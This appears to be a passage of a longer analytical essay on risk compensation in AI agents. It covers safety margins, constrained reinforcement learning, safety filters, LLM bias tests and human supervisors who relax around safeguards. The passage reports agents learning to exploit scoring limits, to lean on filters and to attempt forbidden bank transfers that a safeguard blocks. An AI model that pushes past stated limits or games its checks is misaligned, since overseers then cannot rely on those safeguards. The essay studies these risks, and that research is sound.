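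Power grids and chemical plants already work this way. *Chance Constraints for Improving the Security of AC Optimal Power Flow* (2018) sets a grid's reserve generating capacity at a multiple of the standard deviation of the mismatch between supply and demand. Better forecasts would therefore shrink the reserve without changing the chance of running short.

*Assessment of Economic Performance of Model Predictive Control Through Variance/Constraint Tuning*, by Xu, Huang and Tamayo, treats moving closer to the limit as the purpose of better control. Its method keeps a plant's average two standard deviations inside its limits, which it treats as allowing 5% violations. The method was applied to 26.5 hours of data from a unit that removes sulphur and nitrogen from gas oil. With the existing variability, moving the averages closer to the limits would have captured only 6.7% of the ideal gain, because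 the controller was already about as close as the rule allowed. With the least variability possible in theory, the move would have captured 95%. Engineers would therefore make the plant steadier so that they could run it closer to its limits for more profit. ISA Interchange, a blog for automation engineers, likewise says that better control brings no benefit until someone moves the set point closer to the optimum, unless the plant is rejecting or reworking product.

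Some buffers exist only because the agent doesn't yet know how dangerous its actions are. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) have an agent add a safety allowance to its estimate of each action's cost. Part of this allowance halves each time the number of tries quadruples. The agent starts from a policy it knows to be safe and gradually takes actions it would have avoided earlier. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it stays within its true cost limit throughout. Using up this buffer is reasonable because better knowledge has replaced it.

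A cap on the chance of harm is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of its risk. If the agent believes its standard deviation is 2 when it is really 5, it aims at 95.3 and causes harm 18% of the time under a 1% cap. The agent can also be wrong about the shape of the distribution. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained simulated agents under a 2% cap and found that, in two of three tasks, assuming a bell curve would have badly understated the chance of breaking the limit, by a factor of about two million in the worse case.

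Tangri and Calliess instead use Cantelli's inequality, which is safe for any distribution but requires a much wider margin. In the running example, a 1% cap would require the agent to aim at about 50. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot had to run fast without using too much energy. Their method exceeded the energy limit in 0.2% of runs, compared with 69% for an agent without any limit, but earned a reward of 81 rather than 1,321. The margin still depends on the standard deviation. If that fell from 5 to 2 in the running example, the agent would move its aim from 50 to 80.

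### A price on harm

A price on harm subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward but forbids nothing. Suppose each unit of position earns 1 and harm costs 200. The agent then maximises

aim − 200 × chance of harm

It raises its aim until one more unit would add more than 1 to the expected penalty. With a standard deviation of 5, it stops at 88.2, where the chance of harm is 0.93%. (The agent can't go past 150 in this example.)

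The response to added protection can be of almost any size, as in the economic theory:

- If the standard deviation falls to 2, the agent aims at 94.6 and the chance of harm falls to 0.33%. It would have been practically zero at the old aim, so the offset is 0.36.
- If harm begins at 110, the agent aims at 98.2 and the chance of harm returns to 0.93%. The offset is 1.
- If someone halves the damage, so that harm costs 100, the agent aims at 89.8 and the chance of harm rises to 2.1%. Expected damage was 1.86 before. It would have fallen to 0.93 at the old aim, but it rises to 2.08, an offset of 1.2.

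The table compares the three rules. Each entry gives the agent's aim and then the chance of harm.

| Rule | At first | Standard deviation falls from 5 to 2 | Harm begins at 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit at 90 | 90, 2.3% | 90, 0.00003% | 90, 0.003% |
| Risk cap of 1% | 88.4, 1% | 95.3, 1% | 98.4, 1% |
| Price of 200 | 88.2, 0.93% | 94.6, 0.33% | 98.2, 0.93% |

The rules differ little in the first column, where the fixed limit is the least safe. The fixed limit becomes by far the safest only after the improvements.

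A penalty also stops deterring the agent once harm is certain. If the agent could reach position 300, it would gain 300 and lose 200, for a net 100, compared with only 86 from aiming at 88.2. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, accepts that a penalty is often the more natural choice for something people want to discourage or trade off against performance, but objects to using one for a non-negotiable requirement.

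Sometimes people want this trade-off. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) describes a factory that makes antibodies. The most profitable value for one measure of the product, 35%, is also the lowest value allowed. Staying well above 35% wastes money, and aiming at 35% leads to frequent violations. The paper's method therefore adapts the margin to minimise the combined cost of violations and operating away from the optimum. This is sensible if a violation means a spoiled batch, but much less so if the harm from a violation is hard to value in money.

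### Budgets for expected cost

Researchers usually study limits on learning agents with a model called a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent makes one choice after another. At each step it is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a budget, d. The agent looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that will

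maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

Costs can stand for any kind of harm. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) sets the cost at 1 when the agent violates a safety requirement and 0 otherwise, and ends the episode at the first violation. The expected total cost is then the probability of a violation, except that later violations are discounted, so a budget of 0.01 caps the risk at roughly 1%.

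*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy in this model uses the entire cost budget, unless a policy that maximises reward and ignores the budget would stay within it anyway. The proof works by mixing policies. Suppose the budget is 10, and someone claims that the best allowed policy has a cost of 6 and a reward of 50. Another policy, which ignores the budget, has a cost of 26 and a reward of 90. If the agent used that policy 20% of the time and the first policy otherwise, its expected cost would be exactly 10 and its expected reward 58, so the first policy wasn't the best.

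Suppose each risky act earns a reward of 1 and has an expected cost of 0.1, and the budget is 2 per day, so the agent does 20 risky acts a day. The table shows what happens when engineers halve the cost of each act, and then halve it again.

| Expected cost of each act | Acts per day, no shortage of useful acts | Expected harm | Acts per day, only 30 useful | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
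| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 0.025 | 80 | 2 | 30 | 0.75 |

While the budget binds, halving the harm from each act doubles the number of acts, so total harm stays at 2. When only 30 acts are useful, the offset is 0.5 for the first improvement and 0 for the second. The cap on intensity in Trammell's model has a similar effect. Halving the budget, by contrast, would immediately halve the harm in the first row, because the agent could perform only 10 acts.

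*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that the best policy under a budget is also a best policy for an agent charged a certain price per unit of cost (here, expected harm), called the Lagrange multiplier. In the example, that price starts at 10, where each act just breaks even. If the expected harm of each act halves and the budget still binds, the price has to double to 20 to keep harm at 2. If the designer instead fixes the price at 12, each act at first earns 1 and incurs a penalty of 1.2, so the agent does none. When the expected harm of each act halves, the penalty falls to 0.6, so the agent does all 30 useful acts and total expected harm rises from 0 to 1.5.

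Real learning algorithms don't always find the optimum. Fan and colleagues compared their method with two others on a simulated navigation task, and both of the others settled well below the cost limit. Their own method came closer because it is designed to raise the expected cost towards the limit when the agent is below it. They judge algorithms partly by how little of the allowed cost is left unused, since using more of it can often increase reward. Developers may therefore see an agent's unused margin as a defect and fix it.

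*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that can adapt to a new cost limit without retraining. The agents trained with limits of 20, 40 and 60, then faced limits from 10 to 70 in testing. Across five simulated tasks, their costs exceeded the limit by only 0.2 to 3.1 on average. Tightening the limit can make these agents safer because they adjust their behaviour to match it.

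An expected-cost budget doesn't make every act safe. Tomashevskiy (2026) points out in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can keep to its budget and still have short bursts of unsafe behaviour. Yu and colleagues describe a related problem during training, where some methods let a cautious episode cancel out one that went over budget. The cautious episode doesn't help a person hurt in the over-budget one. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) lists stricter alternatives, including limits on the cost in every state the agent enters.

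### How a fixed buffer can still fail

A fixed limit keeps the agent away from one danger, but the agent may take more risk in ways that the limit doesn't cover. Suppose an AI agent schedules lorries to carry 400 tonnes over a bridge, and the limit on each lorry's load drops from 40 tonnes to 20. The agent sends 20 lorries instead of 10. The bridge is safer, but if each lorry is as likely as before to hit a pedestrian, the danger to pedestrians doubles.

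*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a more general version of this problem. People care about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. If the agent's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could improve its score by taking a little more from that attribute.

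Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. None of the four values can go below zero, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total of 20. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The total falls to 14.1, even though the agent's own score rises from 10 to 14.1.

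This result concerns what the objective leaves out, so it would hold with or without a buffer. An agent that has already driven community well-being to zero can't reduce it further in response to a new limit. A buffer shifts risk only if it gives the agent a reason to go further elsewhere, as the weight limit did by requiring more trips. It therefore helps to ask, before adding a buffer, what the agent would do instead.

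Xu and colleagues describe how plant engineers can make a product's quality steadier by deliberately letting another variable, such as a temperature, vary more. That variable doesn't affect profit, so it can vary freely within its own limits, but the method is safe only because those limits exist.

A different failure occurs when the agent learns that the limit is conservative. If the limit is truly fixed, this knowledge changes nothing. But suppose the limit is 90 and supervisors penalise the agent only when something goes wrong. An agent that learns by trial and error will find that 95 usually goes unpunished. It will then weigh the risk of a penalty for harm against the benefit of exceeding 90, instead of treating 90 as a fixed limit.

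Designers may also move the line themselves once they learn that it is conservative. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) searches for the smallest back-off that still meets the required probability, so the buffer adds no safety beyond that requirement. Control Global's *Extending Process Control Benefits Analysis Tips* describes the margins that operators add after an incident, or because they don't fully understand the process, as a neglected opportunity for profit. Some of those margins are probably wasteful, but others may protect against events too rare to appear in the data. If an accident happens once in 10,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 runs will contain no sign of it, so the margin that prevents it will look useless.

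The rule may also be based on a wrong estimate of where harm begins. If harm begins at 95 instead of 100, the agent that aims at 90 causes harm 16% of the time, not 2.3%, though this is still far less than the 84% it would cause by aiming at 100. If harm begins at 85, the buffer hardly helps, because the agent still causes harm most of the time. Such mistakes do more harm with an optimiser than with a person, because an optimiser operates at the limit all the time instead of approaching it now and then.

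An optimising agent may also seek out mistakes people have made. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets two railway switches. It values three of the four possible settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. If it optimises well, it will choose the crash. The paper proves that, in a finite world where people regard no outcome as perfect, a single wrong value can be enough for this kind of disaster. The proof doesn't show how likely such an error is.

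Neth criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, arguing that an objective might include every attribute in a simplified form instead of ignoring some altogether. Cross and colleagues, who report this criticism, find that such objectives can also be catastrophic under certain conditions. Including every attribute in an objective therefore doesn't guarantee safety.

They favour agents that optimise less hard, such as quantilizers, which choose from the top share of possible actions instead of always taking the best one. Suppose the available aims are spread evenly from 0 to the limit, and the agent picks at random from the top tenth. With a limit at 100 and a standard deviation of 5, it causes harm about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for the full optimiser. With a limit at 90, the figures are about 0.5% and 2.3%. The buffer reduces harm more than the weaker optimisation does, and using both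 reduces it most.

### Language-model agents

Many current AI agents are language models that can run programs, send messages or spend money. People usually give these agents their limits in words, and the agents don't choose actions by solving a constrained Markov decision process. The derivations therefore apply to them only to the extent that they behave like optimisers.

Training gives an optimising agent some tendency to use up a buffer. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes a common recipe in which developers specify an outcome, reward the model for achieving it and let the model learn how. It warns that a model can get better at earning the reward without getting better at the intended task. Suppose developers train a purchasing agent with instructions to spend no more than £90, but the program that scores its work deducts points only above £100. If spending more gets better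 results, training will favour purchases close to £100, because the limit in the scoring program is the one that shapes the agent's conduct.

Even if the scoring program uses the right limit, the agent may not keep to it in unfamiliar situations. *Position* notes that satisfying a constraint on training data doesn't generally guarantee satisfying it on new examples, and that penalties have the same problem.

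In other ways language-model agents may be less like optimisers, because many of their tasks have a natural end. If an agent has to book a hotel room for under £90 and a suitable one costs £60, it has nothing to gain from spending £89, so it has run out of useful acts in the earlier table's terms.

They also have much more information about rules than a simple learning agent does. A language model was trained on text about safety factors and speed limits, so unlike a controller that has only the number 90 in its program, it could infer that harm probably begins well above 90. Like the haulier who takes 25 tonnes over the bridge, it might treat the difference as usable when a task is hard to finish otherwise. But it might also understand why people want a margin and stay further below the limit than the rule requires.

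Researchers could test which rule an agent follows in practice by changing the stated limit while keeping the real danger constant, then changing the danger while keeping the limit constant. An agent that treats the limit as fixed would respond only to the first change. One that went further whenever its surroundings became safer would be acting as though it had a risk cap or a penalty for harm, whatever its instructions said.

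## Tests of AI agents that work behind safeguards

Picture a learner driver next to an instructor who has a second brake pedal. How often the car crashes during lessons is one question, and how often the learner would crash alone is another. A learner who relies on the second pedal may have a perfect record in lessons and be dangerous the day after passing the test. The same two questions apply to an AI agent behind a safety filter, a separate mechanism that checks the agent's proposed actions and replaces unsafe ones. (Some researchers call it a shield.)

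### Agents trained behind a filter

Many control agents learn by trial and error, so they have to crash to learn that crashing is bad. A filter that prevents crashes also prevents them from learning this. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this matters in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all its own apples first, and a snake that runs into the other's body loses. At each crossing, the filter calculated how likely each direction was to lead to a collision soon and blocked the dangerous ones.

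The team trained one agent without the filter and three with it. The rewards favoured risky play, because an agent could also win by cutting off the other snake. Two of the agents trained with the filter also received a penalty whenever it blocked a move. Each agent then played 1,000 games with a filter and 1,000 without.

| Training | Wins with the filter on | Wins with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
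| No filter | 913 | 870 |
| Strict filter | 906 | 698 |
| Strict filter, penalty for blocked moves | 919 | 776 |
| Lenient filter, penalty for blocked moves | 925 | 741 |

How an agent had trained made little difference while the filter was on. With the filter off, the agent from the second row failed to win 302 games, compared with 130 for the agent that had trained without protection. Könighofer and colleagues also counted collisions, and in most of their experiments the filter-trained agents had more collisions once the filter was removed.

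The Snake agents had no signal showing whether the filter was on, and they had never learned which moves were dangerous. This problem differs from the one Peltzman described, because his driver would slow down without the belt. As Könighofer and colleagues explain, a dangerous move looks harmless to an agent that has never experienced its consequences. The penalties helped only partly, perhaps because they applied to moves that might lead to a collision several steps later. The team concludes that an agent trained behind a filter still needs the filter after training.

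*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reported more encouraging results. The agents learned six tasks on a grid, such as crossing a maze of traps or slipping past a patrolling robot, while seeing only part of their surroundings. The table gives the average number of safety violations across the six tasks for agents that trained for 5,000 episodes (attempts at the task).

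| Filter | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On at first, then suddenly off | 1,867 | 502 |
| On at first, then gradually withdrawn | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

Even when an agent lost its filter suddenly, it ended up with half as many violations as one that never had a filter. One likely reason is that these tasks are very hard to learn without protection. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the filter but reached the exit after about 47 with it, so the filter let agents discover what success was like.

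The agents also kept learning for thousands of episodes after the filter was turned off, having had it for only the first 1,000, so they could learn from their own mistakes. Könighofer's agents had no such practice. We can therefore infer little from the figure of 502 about an agent that trains behind a filter and loses it when it is put to work.

Withdrawing the filter gradually worked much better. The probability that the filter acted fell from 1 to 0, so some dangerous proposals were carried out and the agent could not rely on the filter to block them. This led to 27 violations during training, which is acceptable in a simulated maze but not where one violation could kill someone. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a filter this way when it is overcautious and the events it prevents are unfortunate but not critical.

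### A theorem about perfect filters

Engineers have often assumed that a filter makes an agent worse at its task. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a perfect filter doesn't. In their setting some states count as failures, such as a collision, and the agent has to

maximise expected total reward, subject to probability of ever failing = 0

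Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The condition is like a cost budget of zero, so the agent has no allowance to use up.

The theorem relies on a safe set, which contains every state from which the agent can still avoid failure for ever. A car ten metres from a wall at 100 km/h hasn't crashed yet, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer stop in time. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent inside the set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

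Given such a filter, the theorem has three parts:

1. The agent never fails, even during training, whatever it proposes.
2. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges behind the filter.
3. The best policy that the agent can learn behind the filter, when it runs behind the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that is always safe.

The argument for the third part is that a perfect filter never alters the actions of the best safe policy, so an agent behind the filter could follow that policy and earn the same reward. It can't earn more, because only safe actions get through. The proof also assumes that the agent starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment's rules and the filter don't change over time.

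None of this guarantees that the agent itself is careful. Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can wait, which earns 0, cross slowly, which earns 3, or dash across, which earns 10 but might hit someone. If a perfect filter replaces every dash with a slow crossing, proposing a dash earns the same 3 as proposing a slow crossing, so the robot has no reason to prefer the safe proposal and may learn to propose a dash every time. If the filter instead replaces every dash with a wait, proposing a dash earns 0, so the robot learns to propose a slow crossing.

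Both robots are safe and earn a reward of 3, as the theorem implies. If someone switches the filters off, the first robot dashes and the second crosses slowly. But the second has learned only that dashing does not increase its reward, not that dashing is dangerous. If it kept learning without the filter, it could soon discover the reward of 10.

The theorem doesn't cover imperfect filters either. If an agent makes 5 unsafe proposals in every 1,000, a filter that misses 1% of them lets through 0.05 per 1,000. If the agent's rate rises to 500 in every 1,000, the filter lets through 5 per 1,000, which is as much harm as the agent would have done at its original rate with no filter. The offset therefore reaches 1 only if unsafe proposals rise a hundredfold. A rise that large in risky behavior is implausible for a person with a new seat belt, but plausible for an agent that has no incentive to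 avoid unsafe proposals.

The agent would have some incentive to avoid unsafe proposals because the filter would miss some of them. But if the filter misses 1% of unsafe proposals, the expected penalty for each one is only a hundredth of what it would be without the filter. This reduction is Peltzman's price effect, and an agent that learned to propose more unsafe actions because of it would be showing genuine risk compensation.

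Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car. The first checked before each action whether the car could still come to a safe stop afterwards, and no violations occurred in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two standard methods that used no filter. With either filter, the agents performed at least as well as those trained by the standard methods.

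The first filter could be so reliable because a stationary car is known to be safe. Many tasks have no such simple safe state, and calculating the safe set exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions. The benchmark the team used has more than 40 dimensions.

### Policies that avoid triggering the filter

Newer work suggests that agents trained behind a filter often learn to avoid triggering it. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), simulated four-legged robots raced to opposite ends of a small field. A robot that fell, left the field or caused a collision lost at once. One policy trained with a filter in place, while four others trained by standard methods and received the same filter only for the matches.

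All five policies were about equally safe, with no violation in 84% to 92% of games. But the filter-trained policy won 77% of its games, while the other four won 41% to 54%. Wu and colleagues say those four kept proposing unsafe moves in some situations, and the frequent overrides made them play worse. In a second version of the game, with one robot attacking and the other defending, adding the filter cut one policy's win rate from 68% to 46%.

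Wu and colleagues didn't penalise the filter-trained policy for being overridden. A robot that has to brake suddenly loses ground to its opponent, so the ordinary reward for winning was enough to teach it to avoid overrides, as with the second delivery robot. Training with the filter seems to have produced fewer unsafe proposals, which is the opposite of risk compensation. But they didn't test that policy with the filter removed, so we don't know whether it would still have proposed as few unsafe actions.

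Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, made a similar comparison with a simulated car that must circle quickly while staying inside a lane-like safe area. A policy that trained through the filter scored 19.2 and never broke the safety rule. A policy that didn't learn from the filter's corrections scored 9.0 and kept to the rule in 98.4% of runs.

In a simpler task from the same paper, a point moves along a line and has to stay within one unit of the centre, but its reward is highest two units from it. A well-trained policy headed for the limit and braked about as late as it safely could. It stayed inside the limit whenever its starting position and speed made that possible.

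An agent can therefore avoid overrides and still operate right at the limit of what the filter allows, as it would with a fixed limit. Zhang and colleagues include an adjustable margin in their filter, which then rejects actions that it estimates to be only just safe. For an agent like this one, that may be the only margin. It also has to cover the filter's own errors, because the filter is a neural network with no formal guarantee.

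### Asking language models about risk

Unlike these control agents, a language model can read that a safeguard exists. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including risk compensation. The prompt for this bias describes a manager considering a risky option, and it states the personal risk. The model then chooses how likely it would be to go ahead, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. A second version adds that the organisation has a new regulation that reduces the risk.

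The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. A model that moves from 50% to 70% scores 0.29, the average for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Across all 20 models, risk compensation was among the weaker of the 30 effects.

Malberg and colleagues count any increase in a model's willingness to take a risk after the risk has fallen as a bias, but a perfectly rational manager would also become more willing. Safety depends on the size of the response relative to the size of the protection, which their score doesn't measure. Suppose a model's stated chance of taking a risk rises from 50% to 70% when the chance of harm falls from 20% to 10%. Its expected harm falls from 10% to 7%, instead of the 5% it would have reached if the model's answer hadn't changed, so the offset is 0.4. If the chance of harm falls from 20% to 4%, the same two answers give an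 offset of only 0.1. A model that says it would take a risk in an imaginary office may also act differently when it has a real task.

Later and larger tests haven't settled this. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models. BridgeAI Lab's *Ranking LLMs on Cognitive Biases* lists eight biases for what appears to be the same evaluation, and risk compensation isn't one of them. *Behavioral Economics of AI* reports that larger and more advanced models answer more like humans in tasks about preferences, but often answer rationally in tasks about beliefs. Deciding how much risk to take involves both preferences and beliefs, so this finding is a poor basis for guessing how a current model treats a safeguard.

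### Attempted and completed violations

If a filter works, we can learn little about the agent behind it from the harm that gets through. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) therefore counted attempted and completed violations separately in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They gave language models tools to move money in a simulated bank, and a rule limiting the size of each transfer. In one condition the software blocked forbidden transfers, and in another it recorded them but let them through.

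When prompts required some arithmetic before the transfer, Llama 3.1 70B attempted a violation in 82% of runs with blocking on and completed one in 41% of runs with blocking off. Yu and colleagues take the gap as a measure of the violations that blocking suppressed, but nothing blocked transfers in the runs that produced the 41%. If the model had behaved the same way in both conditions, and its attempts had succeeded, it would have completed violations in about 82% of those runs too.

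The blocking probably didn't make the model bolder, because the model received the same information in both conditions and wasn't told about any protection. Some attempts may have failed for other reasons. Without a full explanation of the gap, the two figures can't be used to calculate an offset.

The attempt rate is still worth knowing because it gives at least a rough idea of what would happen if the blocking failed. A bank that looked only at completed transfers would have seen no violations while blocking was on, although the model attempted them in most runs.

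The study's rates are weak evidence about current agents. Both models tested, Llama and Mistral 7B, were old and small by the standards of 2026, and their results differed greatly. With plain requests, Llama attempted or completed violations in 63% of runs and Mistral in none.

### The "alignment backfire" study

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) compares AI safety measures to risk homeostasis. In each simulation, a language model played ten people living in a closed institution, where an authority figure put them under increasingly coercive pressure. Fukui varied how many of the ten, from none to all, received an extra instruction to refuse to take part in harm, protect vulnerable people and keep to their ethics.

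The outcome was an index based on keywords and text markers. It rose with the share of remarks that contained private thoughts or sexual content, and fell with the share that contained protective language. As more characters received the instruction, the index fell in English (by 1.84 standard deviations) but rose in Japanese (by 0.77). Fukui calls the Japanese result "alignment backfire." A follow-up in 16 languages found the expected improvement in eight and no effect or a worsening in the others. When Fukui tried three families of models, the English improvement appeared in all three, but the Japanese backfire depended on the model.

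An instruction that makes conduct worse is a concern, but this isn't risk compensation, because the instruction didn't protect anyone from the consequences of taking risks. It only told some characters how to behave, much like a sign asking drivers to slow down. The other characters couldn't tell who had received it, so feeling protected couldn't have made them careless.

There are simpler explanations for the Japanese result. The instruction was in English in every language condition, so the Japanese-speaking characters had to follow a text in a different language from their conversation. The index can also rise without anyone behaving worse, such as when a character becomes uneasy and expresses more private thoughts, or perhaps when one objects to a sexual remark by naming it.

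### The missing experiment

The direct test of risk compensation would give agents the same task and randomly vary whether they are told that a safeguard will protect against their mistakes. None of these studies does this. The experimenter should also separately vary whether the safeguard is really there.

Suppose a test has AI agents maintain a company's database, and they can finish sooner by skipping a check. The test tells half the agents that a filter stops dangerous commands and doesn't mention a filter to the rest. In each group, half the agents actually have a filter, which stops 90% of dangerous commands. The table shows the share of runs that end in harm, using invented numbers.

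| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent not told of a filter | 4% | 0.4% |
| Agent told of a filter | 10% | 1% |

Here the announcement raises dangerous attempts from 4% to 10%. The filter would have cut harm by 3.6 percentage points if the agents had not changed their behavior, but it cuts harm by only 3 points, an offset of 0.17. The announced filter is still well worth having. If it fails unnoticed, however, harm is two and a half times as common as it would have been without the announcement.

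Such a trial would be unethical with PrEP, but an experiment with an AI agent and a simulated database would hurt no one. For a control agent, the announcement could be an extra input that indicates whether the filter is on.

In the experiment, the agent must gain something by taking the risk, or it has no reason to respond to protection. Mentioning safety could itself change the agent's behavior, as a helmet seemed to do in the balloon game, so a third group should read about a safety measure unrelated to the agent's own mistakes. The announcement should look like ordinary documentation, because a model may behave unusually well if there are signs of a test. Announcing filters of different strengths, from 50% to 99%, would show whether agents respond to the amount of protection or only to being told that they have some.

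## Developers and supervisors who relax because a safeguard exists

An AI agent can keep to its limit and still become more dangerous if the people around it become less careful. Suppose an agent holds the pressure at 90 in a tank where harm begins at 100. After a year without an accident, its operators may check the gauge once a week instead of every day, put the agent in charge of ten more tanks, or install the next version without the usual trials. The agent still aims at 90, but the operators have used up some of the safety the buffer gave them.

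### Drift toward the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research into industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark to explain how an organisation can use up a safety margin without anyone deciding to. In his account, an organisation has to stay within three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, its staff have more work than they can bear, or accidents happen. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways of working to avoid overload. Both tend to bring the organisation closer to an accident. Safety campaigns counter this, but only for as long as somebody keeps them up.

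Adding more defences can make this drift harder to see, because when one defence fails the others usually prevent any harm. If a company has three independent checks against a dangerous action and each misses 1 in 100, together they miss 1 in a million. If cost-cutting makes each check miss 1 in 10, together they miss 1 in 1,000. The danger has risen a thousandfold, but the checks still stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous actions, so the accident record may look as good as ever. With a single check, 1 in 10 dangerous actions would now get through, and the staff would soon notice.

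If three independent checks together miss 1 error in a million, adding a fourth that misses 1 in 100 should reduce the rate to 1 in 100 million. But if staff trust the fourth check so much that they let each of the other three slip to missing 1 in 10, the four together will miss 1 in 100,000, ten times the rate before the fourth was added.

Rasmussen's main example is the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster. Lorry companies overloaded their vehicles, the ferry company took too many passengers, managers pressed the crew for time, and the ship moved to a port that required a different docking procedure. People in separate departments were each trying to be efficient, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used up.

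However, accident investigations are a biased sample. If most companies cut corners, investigators will find cut corners before most accidents, whether or not companies drift. Layers of defence also don't always decay. Rasmussen cites field studies of American aircraft carriers, whose crews back each other up heavily during busy operations and have very good safety records. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns his account into a computer simulation and reproduces the drift, which shows that the account is coherent but not how often real organisations behave this way.

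*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes similar pressure. Anthropic's Claude models learn partly by trial and error on large numbers of practice tasks, and a faulty task can teach a model to cheat. By spring 2026 the company was producing these tasks faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer. In April the company froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Overwork seems a likelier cause than excessive trust in the monitors, but either would have reduced the protection.

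### Drivers who supervise their cars

Some cars can steer themselves within a lane and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver still has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 people in Massachusetts and recorded their driving. After a month with a system that steered, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

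Because the study followed the same people over time, differences between cautious and careless drivers can't explain the change. But the sample was small, and taking both hands off the wheel is less dangerous when the car is steering. The study measured attention and had far too few drivers to measure crashes.

In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. Over about 12,000 miles with the car's Autopilot system on, they set off 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they may have been watching the road more closely or may only have learned how to silence the warnings.

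A supervisor's lapses can cancel a large improvement in the machine. Suppose a system makes 10 dangerous errors in 1,000 hours and an attentive supervisor misses one in ten, so one error gets through. Engineers then cut the errors to 2. If the supervisor, who now rarely sees an error, misses half of them, one still gets through, so the whole safety gain is lost (an offset of 1). The same arithmetic applies to a programmer who approves an AI agent's work without reading it because the last fifty pieces were fine.

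### Safer systems and earlier releases

Peltzman's argument applies to companies as well as drivers. A company that fears an accident may hold back a powerful model, offer it to only a few customers, or forbid it to spend money. Better safety techniques lower the risk of an accident, so the company may release the model sooner or give it more power. Trammell suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may have had this effect. It makes models more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. He knew of no attempt to measure the effect.

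One critic objected that fear of harm was hardly restraining AI developers and might never restrain them, in which case safety work is pure gain. Trammell agreed that developers were showing little restraint at the time. But he expected a developer to hold back much more if a system offered enormous benefits and a large risk of catastrophe, and further safety work could then weaken that restraint.

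Some developers now show signs of restraint. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models first to selected partners, slowing other releases and pausing some training, although neither company was stopping. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. This weakens the objection, at least for these companies, because when fear of accidents is delaying some work, a new safeguard can bring that work forward.

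The same critic made another point that still applies after this change. If every developer is holding back, the greatest danger may come from the one that most underestimates the risk and goes ahead. Much safety research helps developers agree on how dangerous a system is, which may make the most optimistic developer more cautious even if other safety work makes everyone bolder.

Competition can increase the offset. Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and colleagues have studied risk compensation in models with several competing developers, and Trammell worries about it more in such races than with a lone developer. A small example based on his survival formula shows one reason.

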